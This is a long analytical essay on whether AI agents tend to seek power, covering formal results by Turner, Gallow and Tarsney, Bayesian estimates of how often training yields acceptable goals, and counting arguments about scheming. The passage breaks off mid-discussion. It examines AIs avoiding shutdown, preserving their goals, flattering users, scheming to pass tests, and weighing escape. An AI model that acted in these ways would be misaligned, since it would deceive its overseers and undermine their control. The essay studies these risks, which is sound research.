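In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved general results of this kind. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each one. They treated a highly intelligent agent as one that follows an optimal policy, which means it always acts to collect as much reward as possible.

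They defined the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

where $R$ is a randomly drawn reward function, $V^*_R$ is the most reward an agent starting in $s$ can expect, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The formula leaves out $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can settle in either of two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

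These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If only shutdown earns a reward, shutdown has the highest power. So Turner and colleagues also defined "most reward functions" in a way that doesn't require a prior over rewards. For any reward function, they consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If A, B and C have rewards of 10, 3 and 1, there are six arrangements. A gets the 10 in two of them, and waiting is better in the other four. The fraction is the same for any three different rewards.

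Their main theorem extends this to larger environments. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the first part contains a copy of the second. This means we can relabel some states so that everything the agent could do in the second part becomes something it could do in the first. Then for every reward function, at least as many arrangements favour the first action as favour the second. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, and almost any other part of the environment contains a copy of such a state.

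In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli strengthened "at least half" to "at least three-quarters" for one small environment. They suggested that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately. They also replaced the assumption that the agent is optimal with the assumption that it is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its parameters can redirect it from one outcome to another. This makes the results more relevant to trained systems, which are rarely optimal, but the argument still counts parameter settings without showing which ones training produces.

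Several people told Turner that the results depend on how one divides up the states. When a ghost kills Pac-Man, for example, the game enters a "game over" state, but they argued that one could also count this as 5 googolplex different states that look alike to us. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner replies that the way an agent encodes its observations determines what the states are. We can therefore check the number of "game over" states, and it is not 5 googolplex. He accepts that if it were, Pac-Man would tend to die immediately under optimal policies.

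This is a good answer to someone who splits states only in their imagination, but real encodings can split them too. Turner quotes a critic who imagines a student recording every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, no two histories lead to the same state. An agent that always has the same number of actions will have equally many futures after any action that keeps it running, so counting states no longer favours gathering resources over wasting them. An AI that receives a transcript of everything it has done has states of this kind.

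Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further and proposes to build the extra states by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and by the theorem most reward functions favour going in.

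Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case we could remove the threat by telling AIs about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are similar and value them similarly. He has some sympathy for the second option, but it abandons the reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive. Suppose there are 998 dream states and two outcomes outside Dreamland. If the agent values all 1,000 independently, it enters Dreamland with probability 99.8%. If it values the dream states exactly alike, the probability falls to 1/3. Which probability applies depends on whether the agent cares about the differences between dream states. Turner's point about encodings doesn't settle this, because the agent can distinguish the states either way.

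### Gallow's randomly sampled desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, gets her desires by a random draw. He then asks what we could predict about her. He supposes a finite number of worlds, each a complete way that history might go, and gives each world $W$ a number $D(W)$ for how well it satisfies her. His probability distribution over these numbers has four properties:

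- Each $D(W)$ varies continuously, so exact ties have probability zero.
- Every world has the same expected value, $\mu$.
- The distribution for each world is symmetric about $\mu$.
- The numbers for different worlds are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about the others.

For most of his results, the worlds also include the act Sia chose, so two different acts never lead to the same world. Sia can therefore care about the act itself. For example, she might dislike interrupting her calculation of pi to deal with humanity.

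Gallow says that Sia has a bias towards an act if she chooses it with a probability above $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of acts available. She can therefore be biased towards an act and still be very unlikely to choose it. Gallow points out that people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't at all likely to say either.

Gallow's central result is that for any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because reversing all her desires, so that a world worth $\mu + x$ to her becomes worth $\mu - x$, flips every preference, and the reversed desires are just as probable as the originals. Sia's favourite act must be one she prefers to every other, so no act can have a probability above 1/2 of being her favourite. Gallow also proves that when there are $n$ acts, this probability is at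 least $1/2^{n-1}$. With three acts, each has a probability between 25% and 50%.

Within those limits, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose all the $D(W)$ follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an act $A$ leads to each world with probability $P_A(W)$. The standard deviation of its expected utility is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

If an act is certain to lead to one particular world, its expected value has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If it could equally well lead to any of four worlds, the standard deviation is only $\sigma/2$, because good and bad worlds partly cancel out, so the act is less often the best one available (and less often the worst). If Sia has one act of the first kind and two separate acts of the second, she picks the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. It isn't clear that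 this tendency to favor certainty makes her more dangerous, since making herself smarter might leave more to chance if she can't foresee what her smarter self would do.

Sia is also more likely to pick acts that give her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If her desires for the prizes are identically distributed, each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so she turns down the first with probability 9/10.

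Sia's last bias is towards keeping her desires. If she keeps them, she can choose between $a$ and $b$ later, and if she changes them, she will certainly choose $a$. She can therefore reach three worlds, two of which require keeping her desires, so with identically distributed desires she keeps them with probability 2/3. The reasoning is the same as in the A, B, C example, and the result can be reversed in the same way. If Sia could choose among ten new sets of desires, each leading to a different world, she would change her desires with probability 10/12. Gallow says that these results depend on the decision Sia faces and that he knows no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions.

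He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or intelligence. To show that wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting to live, he gives Sia a choice between a safe exit, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans start with pulling the trigger, so if she picks a plan at the outset and sticks to it, she will probably pull it. This strange prediction comes from treating "alive after no rounds" and "alive after three rounds" as worlds that Sia values independently. If she cared only about whether she ended up alive, she would be equally likely to take the safe exit or to keep playing until she died.

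### A dispute about technology

A commenter on Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier version of the paper, objected that the central result compares pairs of complete plans, while instrumental convergence is about what plans have in common. Each plan that begins with "improve technology" might be no more likely to beat a given rival than to lose to it, yet nearly all of Sia's favourite plans might begin that way. The commenter is right about this. In the small example, the agent is equally likely to prefer A to B or B to A, but it still waits two times out of three.

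Gallow had said of a similar model that he had no idea which of the biases would prevail. The commenter thought the effect of technology would prevail, and considered a case in which technology lets Sia make changes to the world that are ten times as large without giving her more actions to choose from.

What can be predicted about an agent with random goals depends on whether it values similar worlds similarly. Suppose an agent wants to leave a stone somewhere on a long beach. On foot it can reach ten spots that are close together, and with a cart it can reach ten other spots scattered along the shore. If its values for the twenty spots are independent, it takes the cart with probability 1/2. If it values neighbouring spots almost alike, the ten spots close together are in effect one option while the scattered ones are still ten, so it takes the cart with probability of about 10/11.

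Gallow's independence assumption therefore does a lot to prevent a bias towards resources and technology. Other commenters thought real agents would strongly violate this seemingly neutral assumption, because they would value similar worlds similarly. The commenter who expected technology to win had suggested drawing Sia's utilities from a Gaussian process, which usually gives similar worlds similar values, "or any other high entropy distribution". These two suggestions can lead to different results, because a distribution with independent utilities also has high entropy but removes the advantage of technology.

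### Tarsney's weaker conditions

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to assume less. He keeps a finite list of at least three outcomes and an agent that maximises expected utility, with utilities between 0 and 1. The distribution of its utility functions can be anything that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so swapping utilities among outcomes never changes how likely they are.
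- It is regular, so no region of possible utility functions has zero probability unless the region has zero volume.
- It is almost surely non-uniform. Here "uniform" describes an agent that values every outcome equally, and the condition gives such agents a probability of zero.

A uniform prior over utility functions meets these conditions, but so do endless others, including many that make utilities correlated.

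Tarsney describes a situation by the lotteries it offers, meaning all the ways the agent could distribute probability over outcomes from there. His first proposition is that if one situation offers every lottery another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the one with more lotteries, because it can never do worse there and for some goals it does better.

The second proposition concerns a larger set that extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. From any lottery in the smaller set, the agent could move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, this lets it improve on the best lottery in the smaller set, so it chooses the larger set with probability 1.

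The third proposition allows relabelling, as Turner and colleagues do. If one situation offers a relabelled copy of everything another does, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it. But the agent need not be *more* likely to choose it, even if it also offers extra lotteries. Suppose going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers a copy of the upper lottery with X and Y swapped, plus an extra lottery. But compared with the upper lottery, both lower ones only move probability from X to Y, so the agent goes up if it prefers X to Y and down if it prefers Y to X. These two preferences are equally likely.

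Survival fits the first proposition if a living agent could always do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it. Free information also fits, because the agent can ignore it. Resources fit less well, and Tarsney admits that real choices nearly always close off some options.

He also proves that no ranking of all situations by power can correctly predict which of two situations a random agent will tend to choose. His example works for any number of outcomes. With ten, the agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome to a probability of 1/4 and leave the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with anything except a single disaster gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the disaster and only 11/12 by raising another outcome. An agent that wants only one particular outcome gets 1/9 by ruling out another and 1/4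 by raising its favourite. A distribution that meets all three conditions can make nearly every agent resemble either the first or the second.

A uniform prior would hide this difficulty. If the ten utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent chooses to raise its favourite is about 89%. That figure comes from assuming that utilities are evenly spread on this particular scale, so ignorance of the agent's goals doesn't justify it.

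The problem does not arise for an agent with absolute power, which can bring about any outcome for certain and so could not do better in any other situation, whatever it wants. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of AIs with a good chance of near-total control than that of AIs surrounded by rivals of similar strength. Even AIs with a good chance of near-total control might not try to gain it if failure would leave them much worse off or if they were already getting most of what they wanted. Power in Tarsney's sense also need not disadvantage anyone else. For example, when friends order a pizza and each would go along with any topping the others suggested, all of them have absolute power over the toppings.

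### Which results survive a new list of outcomes

Tarsney's first two propositions don't rely on counting outcomes, and their proofs don't use the symmetry condition. An agent that can still do everything it could before, with no added downside, is no worse off by its own standards, however many outcomes we list.

The list of outcomes can still determine whether these propositions apply. Suppose it distinguishes a world where the agent shut down at noon from one where it stayed on and did nothing. A running agent can't produce the first world, so its lotteries no longer include those of an agent that shut down. Gallow assumes worlds this detailed for most of his results, and in those cases Tarsney's argument for survival doesn't apply. Their disagreement about survival is therefore largely about whether an agent might care about its shutdown itself. Tarsney's coarser outcomes seem to better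 describe an agent that cares only about sand, but choosing them means assuming something about the agent's goals.

Gallow's central result also survives splitting outcomes into finer variants, provided that reversing the agent's desires still leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the result predicts only that the agent is equally likely to choose either of any two plans. His three biases, including the one toward "leaving less to chance", depend on how outcomes are listed, as do the fractions that Turner and colleagues count. For example, an act that is certain to produce A counts as perfectly predictable, but if A is listed as ten equally likely variants, the standard deviation of the act's expected utility falls to about a third of what it was.

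### From most goals to trained agents

Thorstad has a more basic objection to counting arrangements of rewards, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the list of outcomes. An agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do if those values were rearranged is irrelevant. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Under half the arrangements of these values, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, he would commit a crime under 18 of the 24 arrangements, but having more crimes to choose from does not make him more likely to be a criminal.

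We can make a prediction by counting arrangements only if we assume that the process that produced the agent was about equally likely to produce any of them. Thorstad doubts this for an intelligent system that learns values from reasonably good training data. His argument relies heavily on a comparison with people, and training can also leave a system with a goal that matches the intended one only in familiar situations. But how often that happens depends on the training, and we can't work it out by counting arrangements.

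Thorstad also distinguishes between finding power useful and pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the law. An AI would have to care very little about people to accept their permanent loss of control in exchange for power. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown but, as Thorstad notes, they only conjectured that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

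A commenter on Gallow's draft rejected the idea of a random goal altogether. They thought that the only non-arbitrary measure over goals is the one "induced by the actual training procedure we use to create AIs", and that it is far from obvious that this measure favours dangerous goals. This seems right for predicting what a real system will do, but we can't use this measure yet. Nobody can list the goals that a future training method would produce along with their probabilities, and experiments on the solutions that training favours give only part of the answer. Tarsney likewise doesn't claim that the goals of actual AIs will be anything close to random. He writes that his results are compatible with such systems predictably having values that make them uninterested in power, or values close enough to ours that their power would do no harm.

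## Updating on what the programmers want

Gallow and Tarsney asked what an agent would do if its goals were random, but nobody chooses an AI's goals at random. Developers want their systems to have certain motivations, and they don't want to be killed. A commenter under Cooper's post thought that anyone who starts from a uniform prior should update on facts like these, though it is unclear how far such an update can go.

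### A hundred bits of evidence

The update is easiest to calculate in odds. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that an AI has acceptable goals, $U$ the hypothesis that it has unacceptable ones, and $E$ some evidence. Bayes' rule is then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(U \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid U)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and each bit of evidence doubles the odds.

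Suppose there are $2^{100}$ (roughly $10^{30}$) unacceptable goals for every acceptable one, and we weight them all equally. The prior odds of acceptable goals are then 1 to $2^{100}$. Ten bits of evidence improve the odds to 1 to $2^{90}$, and a hundred bits make them even. Ten more bits make acceptable goals about a thousand times as likely as unacceptable ones. If there were $2^{200}$ unacceptable goals for every acceptable one, we would need another hundred bits to reach the same odds.

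Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, used the same number to show how counting can mislead. He imagined $2^{100}$ goals that lead to scheming for every goal that doesn't. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the network's score. If each adjustment at least halves the number of goals still possible, a hundred extra adjustments can overcome the prior. Carlsmith thought this could require little extra training, since a large training run may involve millions of adjustments. He acknowledged that he had made up the ratio, but his point doesn't depend on it, because people can build rare things on purpose, as they do with cars, even though almost every arrangement of car parts fails to be a car.

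Evidence this strong is also common in everyday life. Carlsmith gives the example of his own name. Hardly anyone is named Joseph Carlsmith, yet we believe him when he introduces himself. If one man in ten million has the name, his introduction overcomes odds of ten million to one in seconds, because a man with a different name would almost never give that one. Even a liar would have many other false names to choose from.

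The same condition applies to training. An adjustment that halves the number of goals shifts the odds one bit in favour of acceptable goals only if it removes unacceptable ones and spares the acceptable ones. If it removes half of each, the likelihood ratio is one and the odds don't change, however many goals it removes. Carlsmith's hundred adjustments therefore help only if training actively works against scheming, and he worried that it might not, because a scheming AI could score just as well. Whether training produces acceptable goals thus depends very little on the size of the space and mostly on what training selects for.

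### What training leaves undecided

Suppose 16 of 1,024 possible goals are acceptable. With equal weights, the chance of an acceptable goal is 1.6%. Training then rules out 960 of the unacceptable goals, because an AI that pursued any of them would score badly. Of the remaining 64 goals, 16 are acceptable, so the chance rises to 25%. The odds have gone from 1:63 to 1:3, a likelihood ratio of 21, or a little over four bits of evidence.

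The developers could now train for ten times as long on the same kinds of task. But an AI with any of the 64 remaining goals gets a perfect score on those tasks, so another perfect score is equally probable under all of them, and the chance stays at 25%.

The 64 goals need not be equally likely, though. If the learning method is four times as likely to settle on any given acceptable goal as on any given unacceptable one, the chance of an acceptable goal is

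$$\frac{16 \times 4}{16 \times 4 + 48} = \frac{64}{112} \approx 57\%.$$

If it favours unacceptable goals by the same factor, the chance is 8%. This weighting among goals that fit the training equally well determines the outcome.

The original 1,024 no longer matters, because adding a billion unacceptable goals that training would rule out wouldn't change the 8%, 25% or 57%. But the 25% does depend on how finely we divide the surviving goals, because Yampolskiy's trick with favourite numbers works on them too.

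Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied this problem in simple maze games. In one, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching some cheese, which is in the top left corner in most of the training mazes. A mouse that heads for the corner does just as well in those mazes as one that looks for cheese, so training on them gives it no reason to change. After standard training, the mouse still favoured the corner in new mazes unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, and about 1% in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish game.

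Someone watching the mouse's rewards would need far less evidence, since a single maze with the cheese away from the corner shows that the corner isn't what earns the reward. But standard training improves the *average* score. If only 1% of mazes tell the two goals apart, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the maximum reward, which may be too little for training to correct. So we can't assume that a bit of evidence for an observer is also a bit of selection on the network, and this makes Carlsmith's hundred adjustments look optimistic for goals that few training environments tell apart.

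Changing which mazes the mouse trained on worked better than adding more of the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that look for mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those more often. In the corner game, every one of these methods taught the mouse to go for the cheese when only 1% of the original mazes distinguished between the goals. The most advanced version worked well in all three games even when the proportion was one in 100,000, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score, which developers usually don't have. These methods also require developers to train the AI in the situations that matter and reward the right behaviour there. That is easy in a maze game, but it would be hard to give an AI a real opportunity to seize power as a training exercise.

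*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. In the paper, a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both under all the training conditions. In such an environment, if the training method might produce any of the agents that do equally well in training, it might produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. In one example, an AI learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer whose labels are always right. The AI could learn to predict whether the code is correct, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, and the engineer can't provide training examples of those, so even perfect feedback can't guarantee an honest AI.

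Like the orthogonality thesis, this result shows what can happen but not how likely it is. It also assumes that the training method doesn't select among agents that perform equally well, so it doesn't apply to a method that reliably favours honest ones.

The result for imperfect feedback is worse. If the engineer makes mistakes in a pattern that the AI can learn, then every agent that does as well as possible in training predicts the engineer's answers instead of giving its own honest ones. In the example with 1,024 goals, this would be like training that rules out the 16 acceptable ones. Even though the developers wanted an honest AI, selecting harder for good answers would make them less likely to get one.

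### Many ways to paint a barn red

Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls it vanishingly unlikely that a mature AI would share our preferences. On the book's website, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…* gives a short version of their reasoning, which is that "there are many ways to perform well in training." In their example, someone has trained an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might have come to care about smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely it cares about a mixture of such things. All of these lead to a red barn, but they could lead to very different behaviour if the AI became much smarter.

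This claim is about the 64 goals that remain after selection, not all 1,024. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers select strongly for good behaviour and that today's AIs are mostly friendly and helpful as a result, so pointing out that people manage to build cars doesn't refute them. They doubt that most of the remaining goals are ones we could live with.

The number of leftover goals can't establish that by itself. A network trained to classify photographs could have learned any of an astronomical number of rules that agree on the training photographs but disagree on new ones. If the number of rules determined which kind a network learned, such networks would be useless on new photographs, and they aren't. An argument based on the many ways to do well in training therefore also needs a reason to think that training favours the bad ones, or at least doesn't favour the good ones enough.

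Gyges was too quick to conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares's case can only rest on counting, because *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives another argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent tends to find whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away. Squirrels, for example, hoard nuts by instinct. To hoard them as part of a plan to pass on its genes, a squirrel would need to understand winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could do that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to acquire shallow drives similarly, such as a drive to flatter users. They add that the training data fit "help people" and "get people to say you helped" equally well, which is the same ambiguity as between code being correct and the engineer thinking it is.

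In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith replies that the comparison with evolution leaves out an important difference. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because nobody had the concept until recently. Language models first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, so they have to grasp concepts like honesty and helpfulness early. Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape what the models come to want, though he grants that one can understand honesty without caring about it.

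This seems a good reason to expect human-like goals more often than a squirrel's history would suggest, but it is a weaker reason to expect *acceptable* ones. Human writing is also full of people who flatter, please and deceive, so a model that has learned from it what helping means has also learned what it means to only seem helpful.

Carlsmith also argues that the range of acceptable goals may be wider than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. He largely grants that a world shaped by an all-powerful AI with slightly wrong values could be worthless to us. But developers could aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and an AI's motives for refusing could be quite strange as long as it does refuse in the situations that actually arise. If half of the 48 surviving goals that we had called unacceptable turned out to be tolerable, the chance of acceptable goals would rise from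 25% to about 63% under equal weights. Carlsmith doesn't think this solves the problem. A wider range offers no extra protection against an AI that only pretends to be well-behaved, and he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AIs smarter than people.

The weighting also depends on how developers train the AI. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to pursue one goal and then another, and each goal was a combination of features such as shape. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the later goal's new feature less than they would have if the goals had shared nothing. The order of the goals also mattered, which suggests that developers might be able to shift the weighting by changing the order of training, but they could also shift it the wrong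 way by accident.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that a finished AI's good behaviour in ordinary conditions doesn't show whether it is deeply helpful or has stranger drives. They say we have to look at unusual cases, and they list many in which AIs behaved badly. Carlsmith objects that people who learn from the bad cases should learn from the good ones too.

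Bayes' rule supports him, but it doesn't require good and bad cases to count equally. Suppose an AI with strange drives would misbehave in 10% of unusual tests and an AI with acceptable goals would misbehave in 1%. One bad result then favours strange drives by a likelihood ratio of ten, while one good result favours acceptable goals by only 1.1, so it takes about 24 good results to cancel out a bad one. If the AI can recognise the tests and behaves well in them for strategic reasons, a good result is even weaker evidence.

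### Aiming and hitting

In early forum discussions about random minds, people were already debating what the builders' wishes imply. One participant granted that the first programmer would determine the first AI, but thought that this programmer's concern for ethics would be a random draw "from the space of humans". Someone replied that this was a completely different argument from the one about drawing a mind from all possible minds. They added that the programmer wouldn't be a random human either, because the job would probably take expert skill and the ability to build a company or research group.

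The change is enormous. On Yudkowsky's map, all humans fit into one small dot. If an AI had the values of a randomly chosen person, the chance that we could live with it would depend on how people behave when they have great power. History offers plenty of evidence about that, much of it discouraging, but nobody would conclude from it that the chance was one in $10^{30}$.

One objection to this update is that wanting a result does not produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to end up with strange goals even though they don't expect its creators to ask for anything evil or foolish, because gradient descent amplifies whatever scores well, whether or not the programmer intended it. For example, some chatbots flatter their users, though their developers presumably didn't want them to.

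We should therefore estimate the builders' intentions and their success separately. Let $a$ be the probability that developers aim at acceptable goals, $h$ the probability that they hit them if they aim, and $m$ the probability that the AI has acceptable goals in all other cases, by luck. Then

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = ah + (1 - ah)\,m.$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.95, with the remaining 5% covering cases such as a government that wants a weapon. If luck is negligible, the chance of acceptable goals is 0.48 when $h$ is 0.5 and 0.94 when $h$ is 0.99. Becoming certain that developers mean well would add at most five percentage points to either figure, whereas raising their ability to succeed from $h = 0.5$ to $h = 0.99$ adds 46.

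The size of the space of minds now matters only for what happens after a miss, and it hardly affects the result even there.

| Chance that a miss is acceptable anyway | Result if $h$ = 0.5 | Result if $h$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in $10^{30}$ | 48% | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 94% |
| 1 in 4 | 61% | 96% |

A vast space of possible minds doesn't by itself make acceptable goals harder to hit. A darts player's chance of hitting the bullseye depends on how big the bullseye is compared with the scatter of the player's throws, not on the size of the wall behind the board. Pessimists who say the target is narrow need to show that it is narrow compared with the precision of training.

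They could try to do so by arguing that many things have to go right. If an AI's goals must be right in 100 separate respects and training gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is only 37%. At 99.9%, it is 90%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, the same assumption that made acceptable minds so rare when we scored them on 100 scales. Learning a single concept from human writing might make the goals right in many respects at once, or a single flaw in the feedback might make them wrong in many. How many respects have to be right is also disputed, and Carlsmith's case for a wider target amounts to saying that the number is fairly small.

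Developers can also fail in more than one way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification from goal misgeneralisation. In misspecification, developers give an AI a goal that poorly represents what they intend, which would include rewarding answers that convince people instead of answers that are true. In misgeneralisation, the AI learns the wrong lesson from its training, as with the mouse that heads for the corner. If developers avoid each kind of failure with probability 0.9, and the two are independent, $h$ is 0.81 and the chance of acceptable goals is 77%. Developers who want to stay alive have a motive to avoid both, but they also need to know how.

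It does give them a reason to check their work. Suppose each attempt hits with probability 0.5, and developers notice nine misses out of ten and start again from scratch. An attempt then ends with an acceptable system half the time and with an unnoticed miss 5% of the time, so the system they finally release has acceptable goals with probability

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.05} \approx 91\%.$$

If the developers notice no misses, the probability stays at 50%. Testing therefore helps a great deal with goals that show up in tests, but not if the misses are like the 48 surviving goals, which lead to the same behaviour as acceptable ones in every situation the developers check.

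### Whether to update the uniform prior or replace it

A uniform prior, taken literally, may make it impossible to update on what the programmers want. Suppose there are $N$ goals that the programmers might want an AI to have, and the AI might end up with any of the same $N$ goals. If all $N^2$ combinations are equally likely, then what the programmers want and what they get are independent. Learning what the programmers want therefore gives no information about the AI's goal, and each possible goal still has probability $1/N$.

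We could instead start with a uniform prior over the AI's possible goals and update it on what the builders want. Bayes' rule would then require the probability that builders want a certain goal, given the goal their AI ends up with. But we could hardly estimate that without knowing how often builders get the goal they aim for, and if we know that, we can calculate the probability of each outcome directly, as the aim-and-hit model does. Knowledge of the builders therefore seems to replace the uniform prior. Equal weights might still serve as a guess about which goal the AI gets when builders miss their aim, or about which it gets when training doesn't distinguish between several goals, but those guesses need their own defence.

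Someone unsure whether the builders' wishes matter can split their confidence between the two views. If they give 99% probability to the view that an AI is a random draw with a one in $10^{30}$ chance of acceptable goals, and 1% to the view that builders succeed half the time, the overall chance of acceptable goals is about 0.5%. Almost all of that comes from the view they consider unlikely. To get an overall chance near one in $10^{30}$, they would need to give a similarly tiny probability to the builders' efforts helping at all, and the size of the space can't justify that much certainty.

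The random-draw view also does badly when checked against real systems. Suppose an AI passes 20 yes-or-no tests of whether it does what its builders want, and a randomly drawn AI would pass each with probability 1/2. Passing all 20 is about a million times as probable if training works as intended in such tests as it is if the AI was drawn at random. Even someone who began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a random draw should now put the odds at more than 10,000 to 1 against it. The tests don't count against a randomly drawn AI that passes because it sees a reason to play along. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a trained AI to pass these tests, and so would Carlsmith, so the result doesn't help settle their disagreement.

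## The dispute over counting schemers

An AI that passes every test its builders give it may have the goals they intended, or it may be scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith estimated how likely scheming is, and he thought that most arguments for expecting it depend on how many goals would lead an AI to scheme. Within months, two critics argued that the same kind of count would imply that neural networks can't learn to add. Since they can, the critics concluded that such counts are no guide to what training produces.

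### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith describes several kinds of model that would score well. One values gold coins, another values something that always went with them in training, such as round gold objects, and a third values the reward itself. These models all need fairly specific goals, but a schemer could have many different ones because it collects coins only to gain power later. It could want to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over the whole future.

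According to the strict counting argument, training will probably select a schemer, other things being equal, because more schemers than non-schemers score well in training. The argument improves on a random draw from all possible minds because it counts only these high-scoring models. In the earlier example with 1,024 goals, it would count only the 64 that survived.

The argument assumes that the model understands how people are training it, and that scheming is a good way for it to get what it wants. Carlsmith doubts that scheming would reliably work. Training keeps adjusting a model after it starts to scheme, and a schemer that wants paperclips behaves just like one that wants staples, so nothing in training would stop its goal from drifting from one to the other. If that happened, scheming wouldn't have protected the model's original goal.

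Even if scheming is an effective strategy, Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict argument. He compares training to a man called Bob, whose taste in food we don't know. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we might guess that he ate Chinese. But he may just prefer Mexican food, and then the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Training might likewise favour or disfavour schemers as a class. In a later comment, Carlsmith gave the town 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The chance that Bob ate Chinese is then 91% if each restaurant gets equal weight and 33% if each cuisine does, the same difficulty as with Keynes's traveller.

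Carlsmith does endorse what he calls the hazy counting argument, which has a weaker conclusion. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody has a good reason to think that training will avoid schemers. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. It still depends partly on the number of goals. He wouldn't take seriously the idea that a model fakes good behaviour to get the laboratory's staff raises just because nobody had ruled it out, but he takes scheming more seriously because so many different goals lead to it.

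Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks. He based this figure on more than counting. Schemers have to do extra reasoning, such as checking whether they have a chance to escape, and training may select against that. Their goals might be simpler and so take up less space in the model, but he thinks the saving is small. If a model uses at most 1% of its trillion weights to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most a millionth of the model.

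### A counting argument against learning to add

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers who write as optimists about the technology, replied with a parallel argument about overfitting in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A model overfits when it fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything with new inputs. More functions overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning training should select one that overfits.

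Their example is a network that adds two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. The number of tables that assign an answer to every problem is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

Writing down one of these tables would take about 179 megabytes. In an experiment that Caballero and colleagues reported in 2022, a network trained on 992 of the problems. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ tables have the right answers to all 992, so the training data barely reduce the exponent.

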